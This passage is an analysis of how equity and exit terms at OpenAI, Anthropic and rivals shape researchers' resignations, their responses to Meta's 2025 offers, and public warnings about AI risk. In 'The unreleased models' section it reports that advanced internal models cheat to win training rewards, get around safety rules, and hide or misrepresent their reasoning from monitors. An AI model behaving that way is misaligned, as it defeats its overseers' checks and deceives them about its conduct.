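| 8 months | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 12 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Whatever its motive, OpenAI reduced the cost of leaving in protest during the first year when it dropped its 12-month vesting cliff in 2025. Under the old rule, a recruit whose equity accrued at $100,000 a month and who lost faith in the company after 11 months could earn $1.2 million by staying quiet for one more month. Without the cliff, staying that extra month is worth $100,000.

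The change doesn't help a researcher two years into her grant, who has already passed any cliff and would still lose the unvested half if she left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, resigned that April. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that included a promise never to criticise the company, and he refused.

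A promise of this kind, known as a non-disparagement clause, goes further than ordinary confidentiality, which protects secrets such as how a company trains its models. It also forbids criticism that reveals nothing secret. Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality when he joined and remained bound by it, but he explained in a forum thread started by simeon c that he had avoided taking on any further obligations when he left. He estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

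Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. The agreement lasted for life, and admitting that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Christian reports in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that when Vox asked whether this was a new policy, the company said only that its statement "reflects reality".

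The next day Altman apologised. He wrote that the company's exit documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published a second report, with documents that made Altman's account harder to accept. One was a letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

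The incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Business Insider reported that Altman signed the papers, which were dated 10 April 2023.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The declaration was attached to a brief that 12 former employees filed in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, though executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading every clause.

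Piper's documents also show how OpenAI pressed people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days, and when one asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned him that he would not be able to sell them in future tender offers. With no other market for the units, he might have waited many years to get any money for them.

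Piper found that most former employees gave in. OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's equity may therefore be true but not reassuring, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works. One of the four employment-law experts who advised Piper, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Under such an agreement, the researcher halfway through her grant would lose $4 million by leaving quietly, but she would risk all $8 million if she wanted to remain free to criticise the company. Outsiders could also misread the silence of someone who had signed, since she couldn't explain it.

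On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and not to enforce existing ones, except in mutual agreements, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the company as releasing "a majority" of past employees. By its terms, the promise not to cancel vested units also covered Kokotajlo, so he should have kept the equity he thought he had given up.

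The promise did not cover who could sell their equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Piper pointed out that the company had not committed to letting people sell if they refused to sign or criticised it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in early September 2026. He had been there four months, and none of his stock would have vested for another two, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. In a post on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026). Anthropic's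 staff had, Coxon wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first". Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of the post.

Anthropic's vesting cliff was six months. On an ordinary four-year schedule, two more months of work would have earned him an eighth of his grant. The size of the grant isn't public, but an eighth of a $3 million grant, for example, would be $375,000. With no cliff, he would have left with a twelfth of it, or $250,000. Waiting was more attractive than usual because Anthropic was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October.

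Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answered a common suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful. He still held equity in OpenAI, which might have gained value from a warning that damaged only Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and any law that slowed both companies could have reduced the value of his shares. His OpenAI equity probably also made it easier for him to afford to walk away from Anthropic with nothing.

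*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his post reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Axios about the equity he had forfeited only after that, so the forfeiture doesn't explain why so many people read the post. The sacrifice is better evidence of his sincerity than of any wrongdoing at Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later.

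### Who stays because of the money?

Research on other companies suggests that unvested equity keeps people from leaving. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studies a 2005 accounting rule that required companies to record options as an expense. Many companies avoided the expense by letting existing options vest early, so their chief executives could leave without losing them. The rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 6 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that the unvested options had kept them from leaving, because the date on which the rule applied to a company depended on when its financial year ended, which has little to do with whether its chief executive wants to leave.

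Stock options seem to delay ordinary employees' departures more than prevent them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that departures fell after a company made a large grant of options to its staff, then rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen in total. A delay can still matter a great deal at an AI company. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in less than two years, so a worried researcher who waits two years for her shares may leave a very different company from the one she objected to.

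Neither study examined people who resigned over a danger to the public. Most of the departing employees they studied were presumably moving to better jobs or retiring, and someone who expects a catastrophe may care less about money. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Kokotajlo described those who left as "individually giving up". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI publicly announced their resignations within days of each other in February 2026. Equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving, though people with several years of vested shares could afford to leave more easily than Kokotajlo expected he could.

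The cost of leaving can make a resignation more convincing. Suppose three researchers are thinking of resigning with a public warning. Anna is so alarmed that she would give up $6 million to do it, and Ben would give up $2 million. Carl isn't worried, but he expects the publicity to bring him $1 million for a new company. If leaving costs nothing, all three resign and the public can't tell Carl from the others. If it costs $4 million, Carl stays, but so does Ben, who is sincere. Only Anna resigns, and the public has good reason to believe that she means what she says.

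Ben's decision to stay could help or harm safety, depending on what he does next. He might argue for caution in meetings that outsiders never hear about, and if he had left, the company might have replaced him with someone less concerned. But he might also keep quiet until his shares vest, while helping to build the models that worry him. The prospect of forfeiting his shares gives him a reason to stay but not to raise concerns.

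Nobody can count the people in Ben's position, because there is no record of resignations that didn't happen. Andrew Benson observes that very few people leave Anthropic, but they may stay because they are happy with the company's conduct or because they can't bear to lose their shares. OpenAI's cliff changes offer a partial test. If more recruits left during their first year after December 2025 than before, the cliff had probably been keeping some of them. OpenAI could make that comparison from its staff records, but it would also need honest answers about why recruits left, since someone who now leaves after four months may be alarmed by what she has seen or may have had a better offer.

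## Did money or mission decide the 2025 bidding for AI researchers?

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire AI researchers away from its rivals, reportedly offering a few of them more than $100 million. Many refused. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei credited Anthropic's mission with persuading many of its employees to stay. If he was right, belief in a mission can outweigh very large sums. But the people who refused Meta also owned equity, and at Anthropic its value was about to rise enormously. Whether refusing cost someone money depends on how much equity they would have lost by leaving and what they could have expected it to be worth.

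### What Meta offered

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted staff for a new group working on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform the human brain. To bring in Alexandr Wang and members of his team, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Zuckerberg also agreed to acquire the venture capital firm of two other recruits, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman.

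The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June that Meta had offered a lot of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of that size, and even more in yearly pay. For comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024 (The Washington Post, 2025).

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that Meta offered everyone a $100 million signing bonus, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that a researcher Meta had hired denied that anyone was getting a bonus of that size.

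Bosworth reportedly acknowledged to employees that Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total compensation. Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* cites a WIRED report of offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year, and at least 10 such offers to OpenAI staff. The dispute was therefore mostly about how many people got such offers and whether they would receive the money on arrival.

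An offer of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year. According to Fortune (2025), Meta's best-paid research engineers ordinarily earned up to $440,000 in base salary, and stock and bonuses could double or triple that. The largest offers were worth more than 50 times as much per year. They were less certain than a signing bonus, because a recruit had to stay to collect the full amount and part of it depended on Meta's share price.

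### Who accepted

In June, Altman said that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. Some OpenAI researchers had accepted by the end of the month, and *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) called his claim at least partly incorrect. At the start of August, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, went on to lead the new group's research team. The researcher Matt Deitke reportedly accepted $250 million after Zuckerberg stepped in personally (Oneindia).

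Meta contacted more than 100 people, but WIRED counted only about 10 of the largest offers, and some of the other people Meta contacted may never have received an offer. These figures therefore don't show that nine in ten OpenAI researchers turned down a fortune.

People familiar with the matter told Jin and Hagey that some OpenAI researchers stayed because they thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence, wanted to work at a smaller company, and didn't want their work to serve a product that depended on advertising. The objection to advertising has little to do with pay. The belief that OpenAI was closest to artificial general intelligence could be about the mission, but it's also a good reason to expect OpenAI's equity to rise.

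Anthropic lost even fewer people. Jin and Hagey named two who had gone to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had previously worked at Meta for years. Jin and Hagey did not say how many Anthropic employees Meta had approached, so Anthropic may have lost fewer people partly because fewer of them received offers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Altman and Amodei both said they would not match Meta's offers, according to Fortune (2025). But Bosworth had told Meta's staff that Altman was countering the offers, and that this was why OpenAI's employees weren't leaving. Altman and Bosworth each had a reason to misrepresent what happened, since Altman wanted his staff to look loyal and Bosworth wanted to explain why they had turned Meta down. Even the largest of OpenAI's retention awards in August 2025 was a small fraction of Meta's biggest offers.

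OpenAI's staff had another reason to wait. A researcher who turned down Meta in July and held enough equity could have sold $30 million of it in the October tender offer without leaving OpenAI.

Amodei explained Anthropic's pay policy in a message to all staff and then on the *Big Technology Podcast*. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level that sets their pay, and that it doesn't negotiate because it considers negotiation unfair. Amodei said the company would not compromise its "principles of fairness" to respond to individual offers.

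Amodei's policy of not matching offers is easier to keep when everyone's equity is rising. When he spoke, Anthropic was already close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, nearly three times its valuation in March. Employees who had joined by March were about to gain far more from their shares than from an ordinary pay rise, without Anthropic having to single anyone out. His refusal to match offers therefore doesn't show that the staff who stayed did so at their own expense.

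### Andrew Tulloch's two decisions

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the company Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI. Zuckerberg first asked to buy the whole company. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. According to Jin and Hagey, he offered Tulloch a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years if Tulloch received top bonuses and Meta's share price grew extraordinarily. A Meta spokesman called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused, and at first none of his colleagues left either.

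Tulloch joined Meta later that year after all. Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. The terms he accepted are not public, so he may have held out for more money, changed his mind about his own company, or wanted a different job.

Even Tulloch's first decision, to turn Zuckerberg down, might not have been a financial sacrifice. Fortune (2026) reported that by late 2025 Thinking Machines was discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation, which would make a 3 per cent stake worth $1.5 billion. Tulloch's actual stake is unknown, but a co-founder who hoped for such growth could have refused the offer for purely financial reasons.

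His colleagues' loyalty did not last either. In January 2026 the company lost five more people, including Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng announced her departure that July, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She said being a co-founder had taken a toll on her health, and The Information reported days later that she too was rejoining OpenAI.

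### What staying at Anthropic was worth

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September and about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November 2026. The listing valuation was about 24 times the March figure and 8 times the September one. Employees' shares rose by less because the company issued many new shares to investors and staff, which diluted existing shares by making each a smaller part of the company.

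The share prices give the correct multiples. Investors paid $56.09 a share in March 2025 and $140.97 in September, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. In September 2026 Anthropic split each share into ten, which makes those prices equivalent to $5.61 and $14.10. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 in the listing:

$83 ÷ $5.61 ≈ 14.8

$83 ÷ $14.10 ≈ 5.9

The share price therefore rose about 15-fold from March 2025 and about 6-fold from September 2025. The valuation rose more, 24-fold from March, because the number of shares implied by the valuations grew from about 11 billion to 18 billion over that period.

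But these multiples exaggerate what an employee gained by refusing Meta, because her vested shares would have risen just as much if she had left. Only her unvested equity and any later grants depended on her staying.

The table compares three hypothetical Anthropic researchers in July 2025, each with a $100 million offer from Meta. It leaves out salaries and later grants, treats their unvested equity as shares, and counts the full amount from either company, as if they would stay long enough to collect it.

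| Unvested equity at the March 2025 price | Value at the September 2025 price | Value at the listing price |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $12.6 million | $74 million |
| $10 million | $25.1 million | $148 million |
| $40 million | $100.5 million | $592 million |

The first researcher would have been richer at Meta even in hindsight, so she gave up money by staying. The third could expect to do about as well at Anthropic once the next funding round closed, and better if the company grew after that. If she refused Meta's offer, an observer could infer almost nothing about her devotion to the mission.

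The researcher with $10 million is harder to judge. She ended up $48 million better off by staying, but she couldn't have known that in July 2025. Suppose she thought Anthropic's share price would either stop at $14.10 or reach $83. Staying had the higher expected value only if she put the chance of $83 above 61 per cent. If she was less confident than that, she would have needed another reason to stay, especially if she disliked risk, since Meta's shares were easier to sell.

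Very few people could have been that sure. Anthropic was valued at about $350 billion in late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). In the weeks before the listing, investors' estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reported. So the later fortunes of people who stayed don't prove that they stayed for the money. But those fortunes do mean that we can't treat every refusal as a sacrifice, because a researcher who was unusually optimistic about Anthropic would have made the same choice.

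### Retention and hiring figures

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated the share of recruits across each company's whole workforce who were still there at the end of their second year. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11 per cent of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18 per cent.

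The retention figures don't measure how anyone responded to Meta's offers, because they cover employees' first two years, which ended before the bidding began. Those employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic only started in 2021, so its group was probably much smaller than Google DeepMind's.

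Staying also paid well for Anthropic's early recruits. The price investors paid for its shares rose fivefold between May 2023 and March 2025, according to Forge. Employees with unvested equity had a good reason to stay through that period whether or not they believed in the mission. Google DeepMind's retention was almost as high as Anthropic's, and its limits on employees joining competitors may have helped.

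SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one. The firm cautioned that some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Anthropic was also growing quickly from a small base, so it had many jobs to fill and few people to lose. The ratios show that Anthropic attracted its rivals' staff, but a growing company with promising equity can do that without a mission.

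SignalFire's later research, which partly covers the summer of Meta's campaign, found that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to OODA Loop. That ratio mixes growth with retention. A company that hires 268 engineers and loses 100 gets the same score whether those 100 were a tenth of its 1,000 engineers or half of its 200.

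### Choosing less money

A clearer test of devotion is whether someone takes a job they expect to pay less, and Tulloch faced that choice in 2016. That February, Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch, who was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI but worried about the pay cut. OpenAI was then offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Tulloch didn't join until seven years later, when ChatGPT was a success and OpenAI's valuation had soared.

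Researchers who gave up higher salaries to join OpenAI in 2016 are much better evidence that a mission can attract people than those who refused Meta in 2025. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares of its own to offer them. Some may have wanted to work with particular colleagues or expected better-paid jobs afterwards, but they could hardly have foreseen stakes worth millions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon also chose less money when they gave up equity in protest.

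The people who left Meta soon after joining might belong in the same group. Axios reported in August 2026 that they included several prized recruits, some of whom went to OpenAI. Anyone who abandoned a four-year package after a few months probably gave up most of it. But OpenAI may have made up for the loss with equity its recruits expected to rise faster than Meta's, and people also leave jobs because they dislike the work or the management.

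All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company in August 2025, but they are also a poor test, because another $100 million would have made little difference to their lives. Each held about 240 million shares before the listing, and a stake that size was worth $3.4 billion at the September 2025 price.

A researcher who puts the mission ahead of money doesn't necessarily want to slow down. The OpenAI staff who stayed because they thought the company was closest to artificial general intelligence presumably wanted it to build it. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. That work could speed up the whole field, whatever her reasons.

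By 2026 Amodei was worried that new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Others feared that AI would soon automate much of their work and leave them with less bargaining power, so those who expected the fastest progress had the most reason to get paid quickly.

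## Do employees with equity still speak out for caution?

Owning equity has not stopped AI company employees from warning the public about their own industry. More than a thousand have signed open letters, and a few have written under their own names that the technology they are building could kill everyone. These warnings are evidence against the idea that equity keeps employees silent, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much each person stood to lose by speaking.

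### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Robins-Early reported in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of them signed anonymously. Four still worked at OpenAI, and TechRepublic noted that none of those four gave their names. The only current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind.

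The signers wrote in their letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk and using vested equity to punish it. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. If that failed, they wanted staff to be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation.

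The group was asking for protection for critics, not for OpenAI to slow down. The people who most needed that protection hid their names. Equity was probably one reason they did, since Vox had revealed less than three weeks earlier that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who left, though OpenAI had already promised not to. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed, gave the company credit for changing its rules on criticism but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

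People who had left OpenAI spoke more openly. William Saunders, another signer, told a US Senate hearing that September that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own (Saunders (2024)). In April 2025, nine former employees joined other experts in urging two state attorneys general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman (2025)). Any of the nine who still held profit units risked lowering the value of those units by opposing a plan that investors wanted, though none of the nine still had a job at OpenAI to lose.

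### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, far more current employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and most gave their names. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, which many signatories expected soon. They wanted governments to be able to slow that process, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

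According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, and 1,224 the next day. Many of the signers were senior. *Pacing the Frontier* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, who had left OpenAI for Meta during the 2025 bidding, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Other signers worked at Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

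The researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. He searched the list for each company's name and took headcounts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These figures are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company, and its total for Anthropic in July was higher than the 5,300 employees used to calculate the average stake in the autumn. Anthropic's share would be 10.3 per cent if it had 5,300 employees. The Google DeepMind share may be too high, because some of the 199 may work elsewhere in Google.

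The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, where staff had the most to gain from a rising valuation. If equity silenced people, that share should have been the lowest. But Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, and its employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, who signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The share of employees who signed therefore tracks management's attitude at least as well as it tracks the size of employees' stakes.

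Some people may have signed before they knew that their employer would approve, but they could have guessed it would. In June, Anthropic had argued in an essay that the world needed a mechanism to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki had called for a global body that could help do it. Both companies filed draft papers for a stock-market listing within days of publishing those views, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

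People could sign without worrying much about the pace of AI. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive.

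It isn't fair to compare the 3.3 per cent of OpenAI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the 97 per cent who threatened to leave in November 2023, when their equity was in danger. In 2023 the company seemed about to collapse. The organisers of the more recent effort seem to have concentrated on senior people, so many of those who didn't sign may never have been asked. Trask also made his count on the first day, so it leaves out anyone who signed later.

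OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the 2023 share sale and the summer of 2026, making employees' stakes much more valuable. The number of current OpenAI employees who signed also rose, from four on the 2024 letter, all anonymous, to hundreds on the 2026 statement, most of them named. Larger stakes clearly didn't make staff less willing to sign, but what they signed had changed. The 2024 letter would have restricted how the companies could treat critics, while the 2026 statement directed its request to the government.

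### What serving staff wrote in September

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

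His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check easily, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Fortune (2026) reported.

Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior staff usually hold more equity, so if equity made people less worried about danger, one would expect them to be less concerned. But this is one man's impression. Senior staff may also be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, and many of Anthropic's earliest recruits probably feared a catastrophe before they owned any shares.

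Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of getting out of the situation alive.

Nobody can offer Thomas that trade. In the earlier example, an employee who spoke out raised the chance of a pause by one in 10,000. Even if a pause made human survival ten percentage points more likely, speaking out would add only 0.001 percentage points, a thousandth of what Thomas asked for. His post is therefore good evidence of what he cares about, but weaker evidence of how equity affects people's judgement. Someone could be willing to give up his shares and still, through motivated reasoning, underestimate how much safer a slowdown would make everyone.

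Staff at other companies spoke out under their own names that week too. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Huamani reported that an Anthropic employee had written in a staff group chat that Coxon's posts were "what we've all been saying".

That remark raises the question of why they hadn't all been saying it in public. Connor Leahy, who directs the US branch of the campaign group ControlAI, said people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". That fear would keep people quiet even at a company that paid only in cash, and Coxon's resignation could have eased it overnight without changing anyone's shareholding.

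The staff who spoke out also did not stay at odds with management for long. Amodei soon said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). On 12 September, four days after Hubinger's first post, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Hubinger agreed with it the same day, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026).

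### The unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, less than a month after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted their companies to stop training new ones.

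The sources described two problems. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, including by going around safety rules. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this cheating, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed training a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training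 new models'*.

This debate is the best evidence that people with a lot of equity will argue for caution even when it is expensive. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, and one that stops training has nothing new to sell later. Anthropic's staff had been allowed to sell at most a tenth of their shares by then, so a fall in the price would have reduced the value of the rest. But the sources were anonymous, people "familiar with" a debate don't always work for the company, and outsiders can't tell how many people wanted training to stop.

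IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading that same morning. The report may not have caused the drop, and any damage it did was brief, since the price reached almost $121 nine days later. That recovery could partly reassure employees who feared that speaking frankly would ruin their colleagues' savings.

### What each kind of dissent costs

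The table sorts public dissent from the cheapest kind to the most expensive.

| Act | What the speaker risks | Serving staff who gave their names | Unnamed or former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement the employer endorses | Almost nothing | Hundreds, including founders and chief scientists | 267 anonymous signers by 28 July |
| Asking for a coordinated slowdown | Little, and shares might even gain | Several, including Gao and Hubinger | Many former staff |
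| Contradicting the employer | Job, unvested equity, colleagues' goodwill | A few, such as Hubinger and Marks, and mildly | Four OpenAI staff in 2024, former staff in 2025, people who spoke to Axios |
| Asking one's own company to stop alone | All of that, plus a lower share price | No prominent case | Some of the people who spoke to Axios |

A coordinated slowdown ranks second because a company could take part without losing its position against its rivals. Contradicting an employer can be riskier for the speaker, even when the subject doesn't affect the share price, because the employer decides whether she keeps her job.

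There is plenty of evidence for the first two rows but little for the last. In the quotes the press published, none of the five serving researchers who spoke out in September called for their own company to stop while its rivals carried on. Huamani reported that some staff were urging their executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, but the report relies on six unnamed people, and it isn't clear whether the staff wanted their company to pause alone.

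The fall in the value of an ordinary employee's own shares can't explain the gap. By the earlier estimates, speaking out costs her about $150 through the share price, but even a 1 per cent risk of dismissal adds an expected loss of $20,000, and contradicting the company always carries some risk of dismissal. She may well expect that risk to be greater if she asks the company to stop while its competitors continue, because her colleagues would lose money too. Fear of how colleagues and managers would react is therefore a better financial explanation for her silence than the value of her shares.

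The sums are very different for leaders. In the same example, a founder stood to lose an expected $600 million, and leaders' public support for caution stops at about the point where they would start to lose that money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to taking only the first step without waiting for others, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

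Employees may also have a good reason to avoid the last row that is unrelated to money. Many people who fear AI believe that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take its place. Outsiders hold this view too. Until the Hugging Face hack became public in July 2026, Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to threaten human survival, opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought the available methods were poor and the step premature. An employee who says the same thing may share his reasoning, or she may favor the argument because it protects her shares.

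Comparing Google DeepMind with Anthropic partly tests whether equity keeps employees from asking their own company to stop. DeepMind's staff own shares in a company that earns most of its money from advertising, so a pause in AI would hurt them less. If equity were the obstacle, DeepMind's researchers should be more willing to ask than Anthropic's. There is little sign that they are. However, Google was also less welcoming to *Pacing the Frontier*, and less receptive management could cancel out the effect of a smaller financial stake.

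### Are the warnings good for business?

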